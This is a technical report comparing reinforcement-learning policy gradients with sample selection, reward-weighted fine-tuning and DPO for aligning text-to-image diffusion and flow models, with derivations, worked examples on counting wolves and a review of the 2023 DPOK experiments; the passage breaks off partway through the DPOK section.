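# Reinforcement learning against selecting or fine-tuning on preferred samples in aligning image models

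## What is being compared

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers train them on very many captioned images, after which they produce plausible pictures, but not always what the user asked for. Counting is a common weakness. For example, an untuned model can draw too few wolves for the prompt "Four wolves in the park". This is one of four prompts that Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used in *DPOK* to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly released image model.

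A common remedy starts from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score an image with its prompt. The developer generates many images for the wolf prompt and scores them all. The developer can then feed the scores into a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning (RL) update that raises the probability of each sampled image in proportion to its reward. Or the developer can use the scores only for selection, either showing the user the best image or fine-tuning the generator on the images that scored well, with the same loss that originally trained it. Selection is simpler to build, and since 2023 researchers have reached conflicting answers on whether the policy gradient improves on it enough to justify the extra complexity.

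### How the generator makes an image

Most of these generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Training a diffusion model starts from a real image $x_0$ and a randomly chosen noise level $t$. The training program mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives the mixture and the prompt $c$ and has to predict the noise:

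$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2 .$$

This is the denoising loss. To draw a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network over and over. Each step removes some noise and, in the standard sampler, adds a little back at random, so that the next image comes from a Gaussian distribution around the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

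After $T$ such steps the sampler has a finished image $x_0$.

A flow model mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image and $x_1$ is the noise, and its network predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. Sampling starts from random noise and follows the predicted velocity back to an image, with no further randomness. Flow models are now the usual choice for large systems. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the shift from diffusion to flow matching among the drivers of recent progress, along with learned reward models and fine-tuning on preferences.

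The denoising loss trains the network to imitate its training images without ranking one above another. A network trained on photographs learns to produce photographs. Fine-tuning on selected samples relies on the same effect, since a network trained on its own highest-scoring images learns to produce images like them. The loss is only loosely tied to the probability that the model assigns to an image. It derives from a bound on $\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, whose exact value would require an integral over every path of noisy images that could end in $x_0$. Nobody can compute that integral for a model of this size, and much of the difference between the two approaches comes from how they avoid it.

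### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People are poor at giving an image a consistent mark out of ten and better at saying which of two they prefer, so the usual raw material is pairs. A rater sees two images for one prompt and picks a winner $x^w$ over a loser $x^l$. The Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set out in its standard form, links such choices to a hidden score $r$:

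$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A score gap of 1 means raters pick the higher-scoring image about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Fitting the reward model $r_\phi$ is then ordinary classification, with $\phi$ chosen to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(c,x^w)-r_\phi(c,x^l))$ over the collected pairs.

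The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for the wolf prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so scores from such a model have no natural zero, and a "positive reward" means nothing on its own. This matters because some training methods multiply by the raw score, while others first compare each image with others.

Two learned reward models recur in the experiments. PickScore is trained on a large set of human comparisons between images for the same prompt, and ImageReward on human assessments of images together with their prompts. Other rewards need no human data. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses the size of the compressed image file as one of its rewards. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs an object detector and sets the counting reward to $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$.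 If the prompt asks for four wolves, an image with three would score 0.75 and an image with two would score 0.5. This rule leaves little room for dispute about the count, but it doesn't measure whether the animals look like wolves.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A policy gradient needs the probability of what the model did, and the probability of a finished image is out of reach. Fan and colleagues and Black and colleagues, working independently in 2023, got round this in the same way. They treated each denoising step as a decision in its own right:

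- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c, t, x_t)$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy, meaning the rule that chooses actions, is the sampler's own distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.
- The transition is trivial, since the chosen image simply becomes the next state.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $r(x_0,c)$.

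The gain is that every factor is now a plain Gaussian, whose log-probability is $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. A program can evaluate that exactly, and differentiate it too. The classic REINFORCE estimator then gives the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

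In reinforcement learning, the program generates an image, records each step from noise to the finished image, and scores the result. At each step, the update shifts the network's prediction towards the move the sampler made, in proportion to the score, or away from it if the score is negative. The reward model can be a black box because the update uses only its score. However, the same final score multiplies every step, so it doesn't identify which step caused an error, such as leaving out one of four wolves.

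Flow models need an extra move, because a deterministic sampler assigns no useful probabilities to its steps. Liu and colleagues replaced the deterministic equation with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every noise level:

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw .$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity and $dw$ is the injected noise. Each small step is again Gaussian, and the decision process above applies unchanged.

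Practical algorithms add importance sampling and clipping to REINFORCE. The plain gradient is valid only for images drawn with the current weights, so each batch, which takes a lot of compute to generate, can be used for only one update. Importance sampling allows several updates per batch by multiplying each term in the gradient by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, $p_\theta/p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$. This correction becomes unreliable when the new and old models differ too much, so clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it has left a narrow band around 1 in the direction that improves the objective.

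GRPO, a method that began in language-model training, adds group-relative advantages. The sampler draws a group of $G$ images for one prompt, and each image counts by how it did against the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Suppose all the wolf pictures score between 5 and 6. Plain REINFORCE pulls the model towards every one of them, slightly harder towards the better ones, so the useful signal emerges only after averaging over many samples. Advantages push the model away from below-average images from the start. Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, so the main benefit of subtracting the average is less noise. It also removes the arbitrary zero of a Bradley-Terry score. Dividing by the spread of scores puts prompts with wide and narrow spreads on the same scale.

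Most versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model moves away from the original. Fan and colleagues could not compute the KL divergence for finished images, so they penalised the sum of the divergences at each denoising step, which they prove is an upper bound.

### The simpler procedures

A made-up example of four wolf pictures, scored 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, shows what each alternative does with the same information.

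Best-of-N involves no training. The generator draws N images, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. Every request repeats this whole process. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes essentially this procedure under the name "rejection sampling" and notes that it works well only if the original model already produces good images reasonably often. For example, if a prompt asks for four wolves and one image in ten has them, sixteen draws contain at least one such image about 81% of the time, but if only one in a thousand does, the figure is under 2%.

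Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves the selection into training. In the one-round form, the original model generates images, the reward model scores them, and the generator trains on the best ones with the denoising loss. Liu and colleagues kept the single highest-scoring image in each group, while Black and colleagues kept every image above a fixed threshold. With many prompts, a common threshold fills the training set with images from prompts that score high to begin with, whereas a per-group rule keeps an image from every prompt, however badly the model handles it.

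The repeated form runs the same loop again, using the tuned model to generate the images. Each round therefore selects from a different set of images. If the first round makes pictures of four wolves more common, the second has more good pictures to choose from.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps every image and turns the scores into weights on the denoising loss,

$$w(x_0,c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\beta\, r(x_0,c)\big),$$

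with $Z$ a normalising constant. The exponential keeps weights positive whatever the sign of the reward, and $\beta$ sets how sharply they favour the top. In the example, $\beta=1$ gives the best picture 46% of the weight and the worst 10%, while $\beta=5$ gives the best picture 92%, which is nearly the keep-one rule. Weighted training of this kind has a known justification as approximate reward maximisation under a KL limit, provided that the loss is a true log-likelihood. The denoising loss is only a bound, and Black and colleagues concede that for diffusion models the procedure is therefore "not theoretically justified". Like the filtered versions, RWR can run once on a fixed stock of images or repeatedly on new ones.

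Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen original model and $\beta$ now a separate constant that controls how closely the tuned model stays to it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the model's own log-probability ratio in place of the score. It raises the winner relative to the loser, so unlike the weighted methods, it also pushes the model away from the bad picture. DPO originally appealed because human choices could supply the pairs without a reward model. In comparisons with policy gradients, a reward model often picks the pairs instead. Liu and colleagues, for example, took the highest- and lowest-scoring images of each group. Nobody can compute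 the formula's log-probabilities for a diffusion model, so versions for images substitute differences in denoising error.

| Procedure | Source of the training images | Use of scores 1.0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | What the update fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | None | Shows the first image | Nothing |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one round | Original model | Weights 1, 0, 0, 0 | Denoising loss |
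| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, repeated | Tuned model of the last round | Weights 1, 0, 0, 0 | Denoising loss |
| RWR with β = 1 | Fixed or new | Weights 0.46, 0.28, 0.17, 0.10 | Denoising loss |
| DPO | Fixed or new | First image preferred to the fourth | Denoising errors relative to the original model |
| Policy gradient with group-relative advantages | Current or very recent model | Weights 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | Probability of each denoising step |

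### What counts as reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about which methods in the table count as RL. Black and colleagues write that alternating between sampling and reward-weighted training leads to "an online RL method". They justify the label by treating the whole image as a single action, so that RWR solves a one-step decision process. On that view, their experiment compares two kinds of RL. Liu and colleagues instead list RWR and DPO separately from policy gradients in their overview, and their experiment compares Flow-GRPO with "other alignment methods", even when those methods generate new images during training.

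Reviews also disagree about which methods count as RL. Uehara and colleagues introduce reward-weighted training as an alternative to RL, but say a few paragraphs later that it "technically falls under the broader category of RL methods". The survey by Liu and colleagues describes filtering or ranking samples for fine-tuning as a way to bypass "traditional RL entirely". Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, also place rejection sampling and reward-weighted fine-tuning outside RL, but count DPO as preference-based RL. The term "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) means reward-weighted training on a fixed set of images in *DPOK*, but training on the best image of each group in *Flow-GRPO*.

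The boundary between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected samples is unstable because the two can have the same aim. If the reward is 1 for images that pass a threshold and 0 for the rest, REINFORCE ignores the failures and raises the log-probability of the passes, which is also the aim of repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The two methods still differ in how they treat the likelihood. The policy gradient uses the path that the sampler actually took, whereas the denoising loss discards that path, adds new noise to the finished image and trains on the result.

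A claim that "RL" beats fine-tuning can rest on any of three differences: training on fresh samples drawn from the model as it changes, learning from bad samples through negative advantages or rejected images, or using exact step-by-step likelihoods instead of the denoising loss. GRPO-style policy gradients have all three, but other methods have only one. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning has only the first, and DPO on a fixed set of pairs has only the second. An experiment that changes all three at once cannot show which one caused any improvement.

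From here on, "RL" without qualification means a policy gradient method. This report uses "repeated selection" or the name of the specific procedure for methods that select repeatedly, even if the original paper uses a different term.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The reward model and the prompts are the easy things to keep the same in a comparison. If one method trains on ImageReward and the other on PickScore, the result partly reflects the difference between the reward models. The prompts have to match in number as well as wording, because a method that does well on "Four wolves in the park" alone may behave differently on hundreds of prompts at once. Fan and colleagues note that training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning and engineering.

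The natural way to compare the two approaches is to let each generate and score the same number of images. Fan and colleagues allowed 20,000 each. Black and colleagues plotted results against the number of calls to the reward function, reasoning that scoring is often the bottleneck in practice. That makes sense when a human or a slow model does the scoring, but it ignores training compute. A policy gradient may need a pass through the network for every denoising step of every sampled path, while the denoising loss needs only one noise level per image in each update. Image counts can also hide differences in the compute used to generate each image. Liu and colleagues generated training images in 10 denoising steps and test images in 40, so a training image took roughly a quarter of the compute. None of these measures suits best-of-N well, since it involves no training but has to generate and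 score several images every time it is used.

Tuning effort is the hardest item for outsiders to check. Every method here has a constant that controls how far the model moves, such as a learning rate, the β in RWR or DPO, or the weight of a KL penalty, and people who propose a method have an incentive to tune it more carefully than its rivals. Giving both sides a KL penalty only partly solves this. Fan and colleagues applied the RL penalty to new images from the changing model and the supervised penalty to the fixed set, so the two penalties did not restrain the same thing. Results at several values of the constant for each method, or at an equal measured distance from the original model, would be more convincing than results at one value each.

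If the reward model used in training also judges the output, a method can score well either by producing better images or by exploiting the model's flaws, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Fan and colleagues used eight human raters, who compared sets of images generated from the same random seeds and judged match to the prompt and image quality separately. A panel of other automatic scorers costs less. Liu and colleagues used four when they trained on PickScore, though they suspect that PickScore overlaps with their evaluation metrics. Scorers with similar training data or biases can also miss the same flaws, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

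## What selecting good samples can achieve in theory

A developer who tunes an image generator usually wants higher rewards without losing what the original model does well. For a single prompt, the standard way to write this down is as a search for the distribution of images $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's distribution and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. A policy gradient with a KL penalty approaches the optimal distribution step by step. That distribution also has an exact formula, and a developer can draw images from it without RL by discarding some of the original model's images.

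### The optimum and how to sample from it

The KL divergence is an average of $\log(p/p_{\text{base}})$, so both terms fit under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}}\right] = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*),$$

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{r(x)/\alpha}\big].$$

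Only the final KL term depends on $p$. This term is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. It reweights the original distribution towards higher reward, with each extra point of reward multiplying an image's relative probability by $e^{1/\alpha}$.

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, restate a textbook way of sampling from $p^*$. Suppose no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$. Draw an image from the original model and accept it with probability

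$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)-r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right).$$

The accepted images have a density proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\alpha}$. The constant $r_{\max}$ cancels when the density is normalised, which leaves exactly $p^*$.

The four wolf pictures have scores 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and we assume the original model produces them equally often. At $\alpha=1$, the rule accepts them with probabilities 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. Scaled to add up to one, these probabilities equal the RWR weights at $\beta=1$. In general, the two match when $\beta=1/\alpha$. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proposes this kind of weighted training as "RL-free alignment", first for language models and then for diffusion models.

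The exact rule is wasteful when $\alpha$ is small. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cut off at 4, and $\alpha=0.5$. The optimum has a mean score of about 1.95, but the rule accepts only about one image in 400. Keeping the best of every 24 images reaches the same mean score, but with a KL divergence of about 2.2, compared with 1.9 for the optimum.

Jiao and colleagues also analyse a softer version of best-of-N, which picks one of $N$ candidates at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. It always returns an image and doesn't require knowing $r_{\max}$. Its output distribution approaches $p^*$ as $N$ grows, though their proof requires an $N$ that rises exponentially with $r_{\max}/\alpha$.

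### Selecting by rank

Developers rarely use the exact acceptance rule. They keep the best image of each group, or the top tenth of a batch. Anil and colleagues gather such rules under the name GRAFT (Generalized Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning) and prove one lemma for all of them. Draw $M$ images and accept each with a probability that rises with its reward and its rank in the batch. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that image $x$ gets in, averaged over the other images it might meet. By Bayes' rule the accepted images have a density proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,a(x)$. This matches the formula for $p^*$ if the reward $r$ is replaced by a reshaped reward $\hat r$ with

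$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = \log a(x).$$

So every such rule solves the KL-regularised problem exactly for some reward $\hat r$. This alone is a weak result, because any positive reweighting of the original model is a tilt by the logarithm of its weights. More usefully, if acceptance depends only on reward and rank, $\hat r$ never puts a lower-scoring image above a higher-scoring one. The lemma doesn't show that $\hat r$ is the reward the developer would have chosen.

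For best-of-M the reshaped reward has a simple form. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the original model's images for this prompt that score $r$ or less, and suppose ties never happen. An image wins its group if the other $M-1$ images all score lower, which has probability $F(r)^{M-1}$. Hence

$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = (M-1)\log F(r(x)).$$

One sentence in the paper prints $M\log F(r)$ instead. The paper's own general formula, for keeping the top $K$ of $M$ images, is

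$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = \log\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{M-1}{k}F(r(x))^{M-1-k}\,\big(1-F(r(x))\big)^k,$$

and at $K=1$ this gives $M-1$. With $M=4$, an image of median score therefore gets an eighth of the weight of a top-scoring one. If the developer keeps two of the four, the median image gets half the weight of the top one, and if the developer keeps all four there is no tilt.

These formulas depend on how images rank, not on their raw scores. An image that narrowly beats its group counts as much as one that wins by a wide margin, so an absurdly high score from a faulty reward model gives an image no advantage beyond first place. The normalised density is $M\,F(r)^{M-1}\,p_{\text{base}}$ and $F(r) \le 1$, so one round of best-of-4 can at most quadruple the probability of any image.

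### The trade-off between winning and moving

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows how much win rate a developer loses by using best-of-N instead of the ideal distribution. Win rate is the probability that a selected sample scores at least as high as a plain sample from the original model. The paper is about text, but its proof uses only the distribution of scores, so it also applies to images.

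Best-of-$n$ beats a single sample from the original model with probability $n/(n+1)$. This is because the $n$ candidates and the single sample are independent draws, each equally likely to score highest, and best-of-$n$ loses only when the single sample scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a divergence of 0.64, and best-of-16 wins 94% of the time at 1.84.

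Gui and colleagues then look for the distribution with the highest win rate at each divergence. Win rate is the average of $F(r)$, so this is the KL-regularised problem again with $F(r)$ as the reward, and the solution is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{cF(r)}$ for some constant $c$. Best-of-$n$ has $F(r)^{n-1}$ in place of the exponential. The two weightings nearly agree, up to a constant factor, for high-scoring images, because $\log F$ is close to $F-1$ when $F$ is near 1, and most selected images are high-scoring. The gap in win rate is largest at $n=2$, where it is under one percentage point.

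No RL method can therefore beat best-of-$n$ by much on the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. But win rate ignores the size of each win, and the bell-curve example above shows a larger gap when the goal is mean score. The trade-off also uses KL divergence to measure unwanted change. In experiments with a language model, Gui and colleagues found that some tuned models nearly doubled the length of their answers, and that the estimated divergence did not reflect such changes well.

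The formulas also assume that no two samples get the same reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. When the reward has few possible values, such as whether a count is correct, the true divergence can be far lower.

### A worked example: counting wolves

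Suppose the original model draws the right number of wolves 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct count and 0 otherwise. Best-of-4 fails only when all four images have the wrong count, so it succeeds with probability $1-0.9^4 = 34.4\%$.

With only two reward values and ties broken at random, best-of-4 is exactly the KL-regularised optimum for some $\alpha$. That optimum multiplies the odds of a correct image by $e^{1/\alpha}$. Here the odds rise from $0.1/0.9 = 0.111$ to $0.344/0.656 = 0.524$, a factor of 4.72, so $\alpha = 1/\ln 4.72 \approx 0.64$. The KL divergence of best-of-4 is 0.22, about a third of the 0.64 that the no-ties formula gives. The 80% win rate does not hold either, because the selected image beats a plain one 31% of the time, loses 7% of the time and otherwise ties.

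If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected images and it learns their distribution perfectly, the new model succeeds 34.4% of the time in a single draw. The developer can then repeat the same selection process with the new model.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Success rate | Same as one round of | Equivalent α | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 34.4% | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
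| 2 | 81.5% | best-of-16 | 0.27 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 99.9% | best-of-64 | 0.11 | 2.29 |

Each round of best-of-4 selection multiplies the effective number of candidates by four, because the best of four images that were each the best of four is the best of sixteen. A developer who discards more images can improve the model in fewer rounds. Best-of-4 still keeps a failed image when all four fail, but a filter that keeps only correct images would take a model that learns perfectly from them to 100% correct in one round.

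If the original success rate is exactly zero, selection cannot raise it, because $1-1^4 = 0$ in every round. The KL-regularised optimum has the same limitation, since $p^*$ is zero wherever $p_{\text{base}}$ is. But if the model learns perfectly from the selected samples in each round, an original success rate of one in a thousand passes 20% after four rounds and reaches 98% after six.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. In its model, a user picks one of $K$ images with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model learns the distribution of picked images perfectly. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds give the KL-regularised optimum at $\alpha = 1/t$. For any fixed $K$ above 1, the average of $e^{r}$ rises with each round towards the highest level the original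 model can reach, and the spread of rewards shrinks to zero.

How much variety survives repeated selection depends on how fine-grained the reward is. If the reward only marks pictures as correct or incorrect, the limit is the original model restricted to correct pictures, with all the variety those pictures had. With a continuous score, a single image may have the highest score. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove that repeated reward weighting then collapses onto that image, and they add a penalty on the distance from the original model to prevent this. Ferbach and colleagues instead study mixing reference data into every round. The average of $e^{r}$ still ends above its starting value, and the model stays within a bounded divergence of the reference distribution.

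### When selection is a policy gradient

Sharing an optimum doesn't mean that two methods take the same steps towards it. In one case, though, they do. Let $R$ be 1 for an accepted image and 0 for a rejected one, and let $J$ be the current model's acceptance rate for a prompt. REINFORCE gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big] = J\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\,\big|\,R(x)=1\big].$$

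The last average is the gradient of ordinary likelihood training on accepted images. So if the images come from the current model and the likelihoods are exact, fine-tuning on accepted images is a policy gradient with a 0/1 reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives the corresponding fine-tuning and policy gradients for language models, which differ only in where the samples come from and in the reward factor.

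The factor $J$ matters once there are several prompts. Training on every accepted image follows $\nabla J$ summed over prompts. If every prompt instead contributes the same number of accepted images, the factor disappears and training follows $\nabla J/J = \nabla\log J$. That gives a prompt with 10% success ten times the weight it has under plain REINFORCE, and a prompt with 90% success only 1.1 times. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$, so with large groups and no clipping it maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{J}$ and gives both prompts a weight of 3.3. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) credits Davis and Recht (2025) with the general result that several popular RL algorithms maximize some increasing function of the success rate when rewards are correct-or-incorrect. On this view, choosing between RL and selection is partly choosing how much to favour hard prompts.

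### Where the updates part

The identity holds only for fresh samples. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows what training on a fixed set does instead, following a proof by Qin and Springenberg. Rewrite the success rate as an average over the original model's samples, with a correction factor $u = p_\theta/p_{\text{base}}$, and apply the inequality $u \ge 1+\log u$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}R(x)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\!\big[R(x)\log p_\theta(x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

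Fine-tuning on a fixed set of accepted images raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the RL objective. The bound equals the objective at the start, when $u=1$, but the gap grows as $u$ moves away from 1. In the wolf example, when the model's true success rate reaches 1, the bound is only $0.1\,(1+\ln 10) = 0.33$.

Training on a fixed set of samples can have the same target as training on fresh samples each round. Three rounds of best-of-4, for example, have the same target as one round of best-of-64, but they require fewer images. For 1,000 training images per round, the three rounds generate 12,000 images in total and the single round generates 64,000. Gui and colleagues go further and suggest that the advantage of online methods over offline ones in language models "may be artificial", because best-of-$n$ is already close to optimal and a model can learn it from a fixed set.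 They leave the direct test to future work.

Policy gradients with advantages also give negative weights to below-average images. In theory, these weights only reduce noise on fresh samples, but on a fixed set they can harm the model. The log-probability of a bad image has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing it down indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a simple fix, which is to drop the negative samples. This leaves reward-weighted fine-tuning, which is stable because its objective has an upper limit.

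However, dropping the bad samples throws away information. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue and summarisation. In theory, the optimum of training on only the best answer in each group is exactly the best-of-$n$ distribution, but in practice the model barely improved on the original. The model learned much more from the same data with a loss that compared the best answer with the worst, but this loss could also lower the probability of both answers, as long as the worst fell further. Adding the two losses together worked best. All three losses have the same optimal distribution, so the differences came from how well each used a limited number of samples.

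The remaining difference is the likelihood itself. Black and colleagues object to RWR because the denoising loss only bounds the log-likelihood, but Fan, Shen and colleagues prove that weighted training of a flow model, if it fits perfectly, produces exactly the distribution $w(x)\,p_{\text{base}}(x)/Z$ for weights $w$. These positions are compatible because weighting the loss has the same effect as changing how often each image appears in the training set, and a perfectly trained flow model reproduces its training set's distribution. The weighted loss therefore has the correct minimum, but during training its gradient is not the gradient of the log-likelihood, so it does not equal the policy gradient. Negative weights make this worse, because lowering a lower bound on an image's likelihood guarantees nothing about the likelihood, while raising the bound at least guarantees a higher minimum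 value.

A policy gradient has exact likelihoods for every denoising step, but any KL penalty has to apply to the whole denoising path instead of the finished images. Anil and colleagues point out that this can change the optimum, because training alters where each starting noise leads but not how often each one comes up. Suppose half of all starting noises lead to a correct wolf picture 20% of the time and the other half never do. At $\alpha=0.64$, the true optimum succeeds 34% of the time, but the best possible under a path penalty is 27%. Fine-tuning on selected images avoids this problem because the denoising loss pairs each kept image with new noise. It also limits the divergence between finished images without computing it. The problem also disappears if the starting noise doesn't affect the final reward.

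### What the derivations leave out

All of these results assume infinitely many selected images. For the prompt with a success rate of one in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that fifty groups of four together contain no success, and best-of-4 then trains the model on fifty failures. GRPO does no better on those groups, because equal rewards give every image an advantage of zero.

Perfect fitting is an even stronger assumption, and fitting errors compound because each round samples from the model that the last round produced. If each round of best-of-4 closed only half the gap to its target, three rounds would take the wolf prompt from 10% to 66% instead of 99.9%. If the network cannot represent $p^*$, the two approaches may also converge to different models. Weighted likelihood training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,p_\theta)$, which heavily penalises a model for missing any kind of image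 that $p^*$ contains. KL-regularised RL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|\,p^*)$, which puts a smaller penalty on missing variety and a larger one on images that $p^*$ would rarely produce.

The derivations also treat each prompt separately, while a real generator uses the same weights for all of them. Training on pictures of four wolves may teach the model to draw five, even if it had never done so before, or it may worsen its pictures of a single wolf. The formulas for $p^*$ cannot predict either effect, and they give no reason to expect either selection or a policy gradient to outperform the other on prompts outside the training set.

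## The first comparisons: DPOK and DDPO in 2023

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) preceded that year's RL experiments and used no RL. The researchers had people label about 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 as good or bad matches for their prompts, which specified a count, a colour, a background or some combination, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest". They trained a reward model to predict the labels, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. They then fine-tuned the generator on its own images and multiplied each image's denoising loss by its predicted score, so bad images had almost no effect on training. This is one round of RWR, with the score itself as the weight instead of its exponential.

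Nine raters compared the tuned model with the original on 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the tuned model's images matched the prompt better. Image quality fell slightly: the original won 15% of the comparisons on quality and the tuned model won 10%. Some of the tuned model's images had unnaturally strong colours or showed the same object twice, and its images for the same prompt sometimes varied less than the original's.

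Part of this damage came from training on too narrow a set of images. Lee and colleagues measured the damage with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The original model scored 13.97. Training on the labelled images alone raised the score to 26.59. Adding 16,000 unlabelled images brought it down to 21.02, and mixing in 625,000 real images to 16.76, with no loss of reward.

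The same reward model could also improve results without any training of the image model. When the researchers used it to pick the best four of 16 images from the original model, a seven-vote majority preferred these to four random images in 46% of comparisons on match to the prompt, with no loss of quality. Compared with these selected images, the tuned model won 20% of comparisons and lost 10% on match to the prompt, but won only 3% and lost 20% on quality.

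Lee and colleagues expected RL to do better than weighted training, because it generates new images as the model changes and can penalise movement away from the original model. They put it off because RL usually needs a lot of tuning and engineering. Eight of the nine researchers tested the idea in *DPOK*, which appeared three months later, in May 2023.

### DPOK: new images against a fixed set

DPOK stands for diffusion policy optimization with KL regularization. Fan and colleagues used ImageReward as the reward model and tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained a separate model for each of four prompts, which covered colour ("A green colored rabbit"), composition ("A cat and a dog"), counting ("Four wolves in the park") and location ("A dog on the moon").

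Supervised training used 20,000 images that the original model had generated beforehand. RL also used 20,000 images, but generated them ten at a time with the model being trained and made five updates after each batch. Both methods penalized moving away from the original model.

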